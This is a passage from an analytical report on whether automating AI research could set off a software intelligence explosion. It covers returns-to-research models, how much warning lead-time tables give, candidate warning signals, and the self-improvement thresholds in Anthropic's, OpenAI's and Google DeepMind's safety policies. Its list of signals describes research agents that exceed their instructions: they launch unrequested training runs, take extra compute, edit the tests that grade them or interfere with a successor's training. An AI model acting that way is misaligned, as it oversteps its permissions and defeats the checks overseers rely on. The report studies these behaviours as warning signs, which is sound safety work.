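Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates this with a hypothetical AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AIs. If the next doubling needs six papers and the one after that eighteen, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each doubling needs only one and a half times as many papers as the last, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. Efficiency can't become infinite, so the model must stop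 applying before then.

*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) uses an even simpler equation, in which AI's research ability grows in proportion to itself. This is the r = 1 case, which gives fast exponential growth. But AI has grown exponentially for years, and in this equation the growth rate never rises after AI takes over the research. Self-reinforcing acceleration requires r above 1.

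### From a doubled pace to a tenfold one

Suppose AI takes over all the research when the next doubling of software would take six months. Forethought estimated roughly this pace for early 2025, as a compromise between eight months for the efficiency of training language models and about four for the efficiency of running them. At r = 2, the following doublings take 4.2, 3.0, 2.1 and 1.5 months. At r = 1.2, they take 5.3, 4.8, 4.2 and 3.8 months, a speedup that an observer could easily mistake for a run of good luck. At r = 0.7, they slow to 8.1, 10.9 and 14.6 months.

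The acceleration factor is the present pace of progress divided by the pace at the moment AI takes over. The first doubling takes 6 months, and each later one takes q = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. All the doublings together therefore take 6 + 6q + 6q² + … = 6/(1 − q) months, which is 20.5 months at r = 2. Each doubling also leaves q times as much time until the end date as there was before it, so the pace is inversely proportional to the time left. Progress reaches 2x when half the time has gone and 10x when nine-tenths has gone, so going from 2x to 10x takes 40% of the total.

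The amount of warning also depends on how soon somebody notices the change of pace. The detection lag is the time between a real change and the point when there is enough data to establish it. The table shows how many of the months between 2x and 10x remain after lags of three, six and nine months. These lags are illustrations, not estimates.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Start to 2x (months) | 2x to 10x (months) | Left after 3-month lag | Left after 6-month lag | Left after 9-month lag |
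|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 27 | 22 | 19 | 16 | 13 |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 15 | 12 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 10 | 8 | 5 | 2 | None |

NASA's processing of ozone data ran about nine months behind. With the same lag at r = 2, the true pace would have passed 10x by the time analysts established that it had doubled. With a six-month lag, it would be nearly 5x. Acting on a 1.5x pace instead of waiting for 2x would add about three and a half months of warning at r = 2, but a smaller rise is harder to tell from noise.

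These figures may still overstate the warning, because research might speed up abruptly when AI takes over. Forethought points out that in 2025 the chips used to train a frontier model could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and that within a few years the number will probably be many millions. It guesses that the doubling time would drop to a month or two soon after full automation. If the first doubling took one month, research would start at about six times its old pace and reach ten times the old pace in roughly four months at r = 1.2, two months at r = 1.5, and one and a half months at r = 2. Nearly all the useful warning would then have to come while people were still doing part of the work.

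A slower start is also possible. The first AI able to do all the research might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of a few thousand experts.

### What the calculation leaves out

The table assumes that AI does all the research, that computing power stays fixed and that r never changes.

The assumption that r stays constant is least plausible where the lead time is longest. There must be some limit to what a given set of chips can do, so r must eventually fall. In the model, by the time the pace reaches 10x, software is 100 times as good as at the start if r is 2, 1,000 times if r is 1.5 and a million times if r is 1.2. The 22 months in the top row therefore depend on r staying constant through about twenty doublings of software quality. If r fell below 1 before then, the pace would peak and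 decline, and a warning at 2x would look like a false alarm.

The loop is weaker if AI automates only part of the research. Suppose each doubling of S multiplies research effort by 2^φ instead of 2, where φ is 1 if AI does all the research and lower if the research still depends on people. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − φ) times as long as the last. The doublings get shorter only if r × φ is above 1, so at φ = 0.5, r would have to exceed 2.

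φ may also fall as AI improves. If AI does 80% of the work instantly and people do the remaining fifth at their old speed, research goes five times as fast and no faster, however good the AI becomes. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps with the apple harvest but takes only the low-hanging fruit.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes "growth spurts" that arise in a similar way and, while they last, could look just like the start of an explosion. Suppose a training run splits its computing cost equally between two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that process free, the run still costs half of what it did, and the spurt ends.

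Partial automation can also speed up research without a self-sustaining loop. Each task AI takes over makes the whole process faster, even if r is well below 1, until no tasks are left. A 2x pace reached this way is still worth knowing about, but using the table to extrapolate from it would be a mistake.

Scarce computing power for experiments also lowers φ, because a million AI researchers with good ideas may have to wait for chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Forethought gives several reasons to expect a milder effect. More efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, abundant AI labour could choose and check experiments more carefully, and small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI, for example, forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models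 trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.

Those workarounds may not be enough. Researchers have had a growing supply of chips, which let them pick the easy improvements at each new scale, and they couldn't do that if hardware were fixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others that found faster algorithmic progress at frontier scale (2.5x a year) than at small scale (1.5x). If the best new methods bring gains only in larger training runs, even a surge of good ideas will achieve little until more chips arrive. Attempts to measure how far extra researchers can make up for missing compute have been inconclusive.

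Training time would also slow the loop, since a frontier model can take months to train. Forethought thinks this is more likely to delay an explosion than prevent it, because developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. With a thirtyfold gain, they might train a model with ten times the effective size in a third of the time.

Computing power is growing, which would shorten the lead time. Lermen cites estimates that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months and that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight. Together, these trends double "effective compute", which is computing capacity multiplied by efficiency, about every 3.7 months, not counting any further gains from automated research.

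### Forethought's estimates of r

Nobody can observe r in fully automated research yet, but it can be estimated from research done by people. Forethought does this by dividing the rate at which software improved by the rate at which the effort behind it grew. For algorithms in general, the typical efficiency gain on large problems was 28% a year over several decades, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year, which gives an r of about 4. The other estimates come from the research group Epoch AI, which measured effort in image recognition by the number of researchers in the field.

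| Field | Central estimate of r | Length of each doubling relative to the last, if AI did all the research |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 1.19 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.94 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.82 |
| Data efficiency of reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.77 |
| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 | 0.61 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 | 0.59 |

Forethought gives most weight to image recognition, where the plausible range for r is 0.8 to 2.4. Preliminary work at Epoch suggested that r for language models was at least as high. Forethought then adjusts upward, perhaps by a factor of two, for improvements made after the main training run, and perhaps by another factor of two because new abilities matter more than cheaper versions of old ones. That brings its best guess to between 1 and 4. It then lowers this to between 0.5 and 2 because all the historical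 data come from periods when computing power was growing.

The adjustments are judgements, and they are as large as the differences they need to resolve. Headcount is also a crude measure of effort, since the average researcher may have become better or worse. At r = 0.5 each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and at r = 2 it takes about 30% less time, so the final range runs from progress that soon slows to the bottom row of the lead-time table. Forethought calls an explosion "at least decently likely" if hardware stays constant. The evidence supports taking that possibility seriously, but it does not show whether r is above or below 1.

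In Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one. In a version on the Effective Altruism Forum, they call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

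### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term RSI and ask instead whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress with no growth in outside inputs such as staff and training compute. It could if the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

- the returns to research, which is r;
- how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable;
- how much more capable AI becomes when its algorithms become more efficient.

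The last two multiplied together are φ, so the condition is again that r × φ is above 1.

To quantify this, they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI calculates for each model from many benchmarks. They take r to be 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. By their figures, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points, so the loop sustains itself only if 4.5 points are enough to double research effort, which is about 15% more effort per point.

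The current value appears to be lower. In a survey, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues spread that gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, which gives about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling the efficiency of the algorithms raises research effort by about half, and the loop dies out unless something else sustains it.

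Even 9% may be too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and a gain in staff productivity raises total research effort by less, because experiments also need chips. But 9% is an average, and they think the true value has been rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come over the last eight points, the figure for those points would be 17%, above the threshold.

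The threshold is at least as uncertain as the estimate. The same paper also lists an estimate that algorithmic efficiency across all stages of development improves tenfold a year, not threefold. Using it would raise r to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7% per point, which would reverse the conclusion. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Research inputs may therefore be growing much faster than the calculation assumes, which would lower r. The loop was probably not self-sustaining in mid-2026, but this calculation could not have reliably detected the threshold being crossed.

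Two of the paper's authors say much the same in a 2026 note for METR, an organisation that tests AI models. They call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and they cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration. They think the least certain link is how much algorithmic progress speeds up when models become more capable.

### A reproduction number for AI research

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar condition by a different route. His "recursive reproduction number" works much like the reproduction number of an epidemic, which is the number of people each patient infects:

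R_AI = χa/σ

Here a is the amount by which better AI could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the fraction of this gain that reaches the next system after testing, integration and training, and σ is the rate at which research gets harder. An improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle if R_AI is above 1, and to a smaller one if R_AI is below 1. In the simple model with no delays, χa is φ and σ is 1/r, so R_AI is r × φ.

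Burtsev's model also includes the delay before an improvement in AI leads to better research, which greatly affects how much warning a loop would give. When R_AI has only just passed 1, the extra growth is so slow that it looks like ordinary progress. A company can also speed up sharply by buying more chips and hiring more people while R_AI stays the same. The pace of progress alone therefore doesn't show whether a self-amplifying loop is under way.

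The delay also limits how fast the loop can run. In Burtsev's model, a small lead can grow by a factor of at most R_AI per development cycle, however much money and computing power go into research. If R_AI is 2 and a cycle takes six months, the lead can at most double every six months. This is more reassuring than the earlier model, in which the doubling time shrinks without limit, but only if the cycle stays at six months.

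Burtsev runs several scenarios with a half-year delay. Without feedback, AGI arrives after 24 years and superintelligence 72 years later. With the strongest feedback he tries, AGI arrives after four and a half years and superintelligence less than six months later. In a milder scenario, R_AI rises slightly above 1 and drops back well before AGI, yet AGI comes 11 years sooner than without feedback. He chose the strength of the feedback to show different kinds of behaviour, not to make forecasts, and acknowledges that no direct empirical estimates of it exist.

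His result about several developers is more immediately useful. Suppose an improvement at either of two companies leads to a further improvement 0.7 times as large at that company and another 0.4 times as large at the other. Neither company's loop would sustain itself alone, but the total across both is 1.1 times the original improvement, so improvements grow as they circulate. A monitor that measured only one company's internal loop would miss this growth.

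### Whether new data could settle the argument

At the Georgetown workshop, people expecting rapid progress and people expecting a plateau interpreted the same observations differently. Toner and colleagues draw a deeper objection from this, that new data may not settle the matter in advance. They describe four ways automation could unfold, which would look roughly like this:

| Account | AI's share of research tasks | Pace of progress | What is left for people |
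|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Rises to nearly everything | Keeps rising | Less and less |
| Fizzle | Keeps rising | Rises, then levels off early | Less and less |
| Bottleneck (Amdahl's law) | Rises, then stops | Rises to a ceiling | The same few hard tasks |
| Expanding pie | Rises for existing tasks | May rise a great deal | New tasks that keep appearing |

In the early stages, all four predict that AI will take over more tasks and that research will speed up somewhat. So the objection is right about the easiest evidence to get. For example, a company's announcement that AI now writes most of its code fits what both camps already expected.

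In the model, if AI did all the research and r were far from 1, the data would probably soon show which camp was right. The second doubling takes 4.2 months at r = 2 and a year at r = 0.5. Values close to 1 are much harder to tell apart. The second doubling takes 5.3 months at r = 1.2 and 6.5 months at r = 0.9, while Epoch's estimate of the doubling time for language models had a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months, even with eleven years of data. But at r = 1.2 the pace of progress takes more than two years to double, so the cases that need the most data also leave the most time to collect it. This would not hold if research sped up abruptly when AI took over.

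Measurements of past progress cannot rule out a future stall. A sceptic can accept that doublings have been getting faster and still expect r to collapse next year, and Forethought agrees that r must fall eventually. This is a serious problem for forecasting where AI will end up, but it matters less for a warning, because progress that is slowing down could also be dangerous. If the first doubling took a month and r were 0.7, software would still improve about thirtyfold in the first year. A board or government deciding what to do in the coming months might need the same precautions whether or not the sceptics were right.

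The objection is stronger for effects outside the AI companies. Some workshop participants thought it obvious that AI able to automate AI research would be good at most other things. Others expected it to need large amounts of new data, or slow trial and error, in each new field. Cunningham and colleagues allow for a "narrow" acceleration, confined to tasks such as coding and mathematics where checking an answer is easy. A rapid rise in research ability would fit both views. If new fields do require this extra data or trial and error, people would have more time between the automation of AI research and large effects elsewhere. Toner and colleagues suggest tracking how much data AI systems need to learn an unfamiliar task, which would give direct evidence on this question.

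Some of the remaining uncertainty comes from missing data. Burtsev wants researchers to estimate how much each gain in AI's research ability adds to the next, which might reveal a self-amplifying loop before progress visibly speeds up. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly giving teams different amounts of labour and computing power. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The answers would be rough but would help show how tightly computing power limits the loop. AI companies could also publish how much of their research budgets they spend on running AI models, since Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on this.

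## What would count as a warning

Nobody can directly measure the returns to research or the strength of the feedback loop, so a warning would have to be something that a company's employees or outsiders could notice. The table lists six candidates. Some are events, which happen on a particular day, and some are trends. One is a staged demonstration, which is a test set up to find out whether AI can do a certain thing.

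### Candidate signals

| Signal | Kind | Leads or lags | Innocent cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pace of progress doubles and stays doubled | Trend | Lags | More chips, more staff or a new method found by people |
| An AI designs and trains a better small model unaided | Staged demonstration | Leads | The AI repeats published methods or exploits the test |
| AI finds a large efficiency gain | Event | Leads slightly | Luck, a weak starting point, or a key idea from a person |
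| The gap between internal and released models widens | Trend | Lags inside the company, may lead for everyone else | Safety work, or too few chips to serve customers |
| Staff cannot explain why new models are better | Event at first, then a trend | Either | Researchers have long used methods they only half understand |
| Research agents exceed their instructions | Event | Either | Vague instructions or a badly secured test |

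A sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress is the most direct evidence, because a faster pace is what people fear. It also shows up late, since test scores are among the last things to change. Human researchers can cause a doubling too. When OpenAI revised its safety rules in April 2025, it was developing and releasing better models more often than ever, and it credited this to advances in training models to reason.

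The staged demonstration would come much earlier. A company could give an AI a small model and a fixed amount of computing power, and ask it to build a better model without human help. The demonstration would be convincing only if the AI chose the design, data and training method itself, and the new model beat what a human team achieved with the same computing power, on tests the AI had never seen. Even then, the AI might have copied a recipe from its training data, and the gain might disappear in larger models.

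RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR, is a partial version of this test. In 2025, Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reported that models did better than people on it for the first two hours and then fell behind. Those models are now old, but METR's Charles Foster made a point about the benchmark that still applies. He called it an early warning sign because its tasks are self-contained and simple to check, which makes them much easier than real AI research. A high score therefore comes well before full automation, so it cannot show that full automation is close. The Claude agents that nearly closed the gap between weak and strong supervision in April 2026 did work closer to real research, but people had chosen their problem.

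An efficiency gain found by AI would be a warning only if it was large and mostly the AI's own work. Developers already expect small gains. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a coding agent meant to improve algorithms, including those used to train the models it runs on. It can be hard to tell how much of a gain is the AI's own work. If a company runs thousands of automated searches, some will succeed by chance, and a person may have chosen the right problem for the agent. Companies may not track the AI's contribution either. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found no systematic reporting by AI companies on how much of the improvement in their models comes from AI-generated ideas.

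The gap between internal and released models matters because a company whose AI does most of its research has a reason to keep its best model to itself. Most of the researchers Transformer interviewed in 2025 thought companies were only one release ahead of the public. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, said companies didn't release more advanced models because they didn't have any. Tom Davidson of Forethought expected the gap to widen once internal AI drove most of the progress. But a gap can also open for safety reasons. OpenAI's model Astra needed stronger safeguards because of its hacking ability, and outsiders would struggle to tell a delay for that purpose from a decision to keep the model for internal use. The length of the delay is also a poor measure of the gap, because a three-month delay hides twice as much progress if the pace of progress doubles.

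Unexplained improvements are the hardest of the six to judge, since researchers have often adopted training methods that work for reasons nobody fully understands, though they knew what they had changed. It would be more worrying if an AI had altered thousands of details of a training run, the new model was much better, and no staff member could say which changes mattered or check the AI's own account. Anthropic warned investors of something like this. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing in which the company said that as Claude speeds up its work, it "may lose visibility across certain processes", which could become hard for any group of people to understand and control. Staff could lose track in this way while progress was still fairly slow, or only after it had sped up.

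Research agents that exceed their instructions might start training runs nobody asked for, take extra computing power or edit the tests that grade them. Like the Hugging Face break-in, such behaviour is mainly evidence about how well developers can control AI, not how fast it is improving. An agent that interfered with its successor's training would be evidence about both. Sarma and colleagues note that research agents already have an insider's access to a company's code, data and models, so an attacker who took over an agent could subtly influence future systems.

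OpenAI has a fixed response to this last signal. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a likely violation of a critical security boundary alerts the safety, security and research teams, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The teams are therefore expected to pause when in doubt, which is unusual among the rules AI companies have written.

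Two signals together are much stronger evidence than either alone. Extra chips could explain a doubled pace of progress, and luck could explain one big discovery by an AI. Neither chips nor luck would explain a year of doubled progress in which, according to the company's records, most of the gains came from its agents' ideas. As of October 2026, Sarma and colleagues knew of no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its successors.

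### Anthropic's threshold

The written thresholds mostly concern the pace of progress and AI's ability to replace researchers. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 8 July 2026 has a threshold for "automated R&D" that the company can reach in either of two ways.

The first is a model that could fully substitute for "our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. Anthropic would only have to conclude that the model could replace these employees, even if it kept all of them.

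The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has three conditions:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities overall to improve at double the baseline rate.
- It must be plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration must seem likely.

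Doubling the rate of progress here means that one year brings as much progress as two years at the baseline rate. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. Because gains multiply, doubling that rate would produce an 81-fold gain in one year, rather than 18-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity does not count by itself, since it may not double the rate of progress.

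The new pace also has to be double both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. If the expected pace were 10 points a year on some index and the fastest earlier pace were 15, the threshold would be 30 points a year.

Crossing the threshold does not automatically trigger a pause. Anthropic must get an outside review of its risk report if it has removed important information from the public version. It promises to delay development as needed if it is clearly ahead of all competitors and cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with similar models has strong precautions, it also promises to match them. In other cases, it may pause but has not promised to.

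### How Anthropic's definition changed

The first version of the policy, in September 2023, had a threshold for autonomous replication, roughly a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running, but none for AI research. In October 2024 Anthropic reduced the replication threshold to a checkpoint for further testing and added a threshold for AI that could significantly advance AI development. In March 2025 it split the new threshold into two levels. The lower was the ability to fully automate entry-level research work, and the higher was the ability to dramatically accelerate AI development.

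The lower level soon became hard to apply. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than the company would like. Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The current version has no entry-level threshold, although Anthropic writes in it that an earlier or more easily measured one might be sensible. Dropping a threshold just as models approach it looks bad, but Anthropic had already promised to report on the risk of sabotage for every later model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

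The February version defined the doubling as AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that this could mean either that capabilities improved twice as fast or that researchers became twice as productive. In April Anthropic chose the first meaning and called the change a clarification. The choice matters because the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported might have met the threshold by itself under the second meaning.

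The July revision addressed the case where AI doubles the pace of progress compared with a world without it, but the pace stays constant. This could happen if good ideas became harder to find and chips scarcer, so that progress would have slowed by half without AI. Anthropic decided that a constant or slowing pace does not count, because the trend might simply continue. It wants to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, which it admits "has proven difficult to operationalize".

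That reasoning works if the drag on progress is permanent. If it comes from a temporary chip shortage, a company that has already handed much of its research to AI could double its pace of progress soon after the shortage ends.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for self-improvement. A model reaches the first, High, if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. OpenAI must then protect the model with stronger security. The framework describes this level as a sign that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate, and as a deadline for progress on the safety work the next level will need.

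A model reaches Critical if it can improve itself recursively, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research. OpenAI gives two indicators, either of which would show this. The leading indicator is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is a model that brings about a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, "in 1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024" and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is a generation every four weeks, which implies that a generation took about twenty weeks in 2024. At Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

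OpenAI's original framework of December 2023 put self-improvement under "model autonomy", together with a model's ability to act for long periods and to copy itself. OpenAI gave it a separate category in April 2025 because a rapid acceleration would be hard to track and perhaps impossible to reverse. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that the April revision was the framework's first and that it also abolished the low and medium risk levels.

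In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the framework because recent progress called for a broader approach. It was still using the existing framework on 1 September, when it designated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*. Like the rule for self-improvement, the rule for Critical cybersecurity requires OpenAI to halt until it has specified safeguards. With Astra, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, and presented the designation together with safeguards for release. A halt over self-improvement could be similarly brief, because OpenAI decides which safeguards are enough.

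An essay on an AI safety forum, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, argues that the Critical threshold comes too late and that nobody could measure it. If progress jumped straight to five times its old pace and "several months" meant six, about three years' worth of progress would occur before the lagging indicator was met (five times six months is two and a half years, and a gradual build-up would add to that). The framework also gives no test for a superhuman research scientist and does not define a generational improvement. The objection about measurement is hard to answer because one of OpenAI's own criteria for tracking a risk this way is that it can be measured. The essay also mentions a clause that lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable model without them, though OpenAI would have to say so publicly and remain more protective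 than the competitor.

### Google DeepMind's levels

The 17 April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also has two levels for machine-learning research. A model reaches the "acceleration" level if people have used it to speed up AI development, resulting in "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". It reaches the "automation" level if it can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost.

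Google DeepMind recommends security to prevent theft of models at both levels, with stronger security at the automation level. The company also reviews the risks before releasing such a model or using it internally for sensitive purposes, including automated AI research. It does not require that review for further development of the model.

Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" slightly below each level, to allow for models that might reach the level before the next full assessment. This is closer to an early warning than anything in the other two policies. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company may respond by moving the threshold if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the level. That is reasonable if the first setting was too cautious, but it would also let a company get used to alarms, as NASA did with its O-rings.

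Google can also use its own rate of progress in AI research as evidence. With biological weapons or hacking, an outsider might get more out of a model than Google's testers did. But Google does not expect any outsider to put much more effort into AI research than it does, so what its own researchers achieve with a model is a fair guide to what the model can do.

These definitions have changed less visibly than Anthropic's. Machine-learning research was already a risk domain in the first version, of May 2024, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*. Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened its definitions in the third version. The April 2026 update merged the machine-learning research domain with the risk of misaligned AI. A commentary on that update, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls it an improvement overall but criticises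 its reliance on internal judgement.

### What each threshold would catch

| Threshold | Trigger | Timing | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, replacement | AI could replace all researchers and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five | Can lead | AI that does nearly everything while people keep a few tasks |
| Anthropic, pace | Observed or expected 2x, plausibly due in substantial part to AI | Can lead, if the forecast is good | AI's contribution when other factors slow progress |
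| OpenAI, High | AI as useful as a good engineer for every researcher | Leads | Whether the help makes progress faster |
| OpenAI, Critical (agent) | Superhuman AI research scientist | Leads, but only just | Many ordinary agents that are powerful together |
| OpenAI, Critical (pace) | 5x for several months | Lags | Any loop slower than 5x |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI use has made progress substantially faster | Lags | Unclear, because "substantially" has no number |
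| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do the work of any team improving AI, at similar cost | Can lead | AI that is able but still expensive |

The difference between 2x and 5x is large in practice. In the simple model of a self-improvement loop, with r at 2, the pace takes about six months to go from 2x to 5x. If OpenAI then waited three months to be sure that the speed-up was lasting, the pace would reach about 19x. With r at 1.2, the pace after the same wait would be about 7x. The requirement to wait therefore does more harm when the loop is faster.

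Cost also affects the timing. Suppose a model could do everything a company's researchers do, at five times the price. The model would meet Anthropic's first condition but probably not Google DeepMind's automation level. By Forethought's rough figure for 2025, the efficiency of running a model doubled about every four months. At that rate, the price would take about nine months to fall to the human level, which is a long time if the company expects to use the model as soon as it is affordable.

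All three companies could have trouble classifying AI that does nine-tenths of the research while senior staff still choose the direction. Suppose this raises the pace to 1.8x. OpenAI's High level would apply, but its Critical level would not. Google DeepMind's acceleration level might apply, and Anthropic's threshold would apply only if the company expected the pace to reach 2x. A warning should show whether a company in this position is stuck at a bottleneck or a few months from removing it.

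Pace measurements arrive late, and Anthropic's policy handles this better than the others because the phrase "observe or expect" lets the company act on a forecast before the data come in. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check. When Anthropic determined in November 2026 that it had met the threshold, it relied on expectations about future models, and Zinner notes that readers had too little of the forecasting evidence to assess the decision.

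The threshold that comes latest has the strictest response. OpenAI promises to halt development, but only at its Critical threshold, while Anthropic may act on an expected doubling but commits to much less. This makes some sense, since a company will more readily accept a demanding obligation if it seems remote. But as a result, none of the three companies has promised to stop at the point when stopping would leave the most time.

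The essay on OpenAI's red line proposes a more concrete alternative, in which developers would halt when a model's time horizon, as METR measures it, reached two months. The time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, here 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A good researcher needs roughly two months to produce a paper for a leading conference. An independent body would make the decision. That would be a large change because, according to the essay, self-improvement was the only risk category in the safety document for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that no outside evaluator had tested. A numerical limit would be harder to reinterpret later, but someone would first have to build a reliable test out of two-month tasks.

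OpenAI has proposed a different measure for the whole industry. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, want shared capability thresholds based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. It adds that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code. The first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor what models are doing. This would turn something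 close to the fifth signal in the list, the point at which a company's own staff can no longer follow the work, into a formal warning.

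## Measuring the pace of AI progress

Anthropic's threshold depends on AI improving at twice a baseline rate, and one of OpenAI's depends on it improving at five times the pace of 2024. Applying either threshold requires measuring how fast AI is improving, which has no natural unit. Researchers use three stand-ins: an index that combines many tests, the length of the tasks a model can complete, and the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability.

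### From test scores to an index

A single benchmark can measure only a short stretch of progress. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right and their scores no longer show which is better. A test hard enough for today's models would have been just as useless for comparing models in 2022, because every model would have scored close to zero.

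*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) links tests through the models that took more than one of them. Suppose model A scores 60% on an old test, model B scores 95% on the old test and 30% on a new one, and model C scores 70% on the new one. A and C have no test in common, but B's two scores show how much harder the new test is, and so roughly how far C is ahead of A.

The method assumes that every score follows the same formula:

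score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise as models improve. σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, a model one unit above that scores 73%, two units above scores 88%, and three units above scores 95%, so scores flatten near the top even if capability rises steadily. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce the known scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and left out any model with three or fewer scores.

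The formula uses only the difference between C and D, so the researchers have to choose a zero and a unit, as with a temperature scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same method, and Epoch AI fixes its scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. When Epoch launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon that METR measures. Old scores shift a little whenever new results arrive, because Epoch fits all the models together. Anthropic has its own version, which adds internal tests to the public ones, according to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

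A single capability score cannot show how a model's performance varies across tasks. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall scores predicted, and worse on one that involved images.

The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises a more basic objection by comparing the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 equals the step from 85 to 100 only because psychologists built the scale that way. If the spacing is a modelling choice, any claim that progress along the scale has doubled depends on that choice. The spacing does have some meaning, since on any given test each extra point multiplies the ratio of right answers to wrong ones by the same factor. But Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line with cut-offs at 0% and 100% in place of the S-curve, and it fitted about equally well, so the data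 do not identify one correct spacing. Small changes of pace on the index are therefore weak evidence, though only a very odd scale would make steady progress look like a lasting fivefold acceleration.

### The acceleration of 2024

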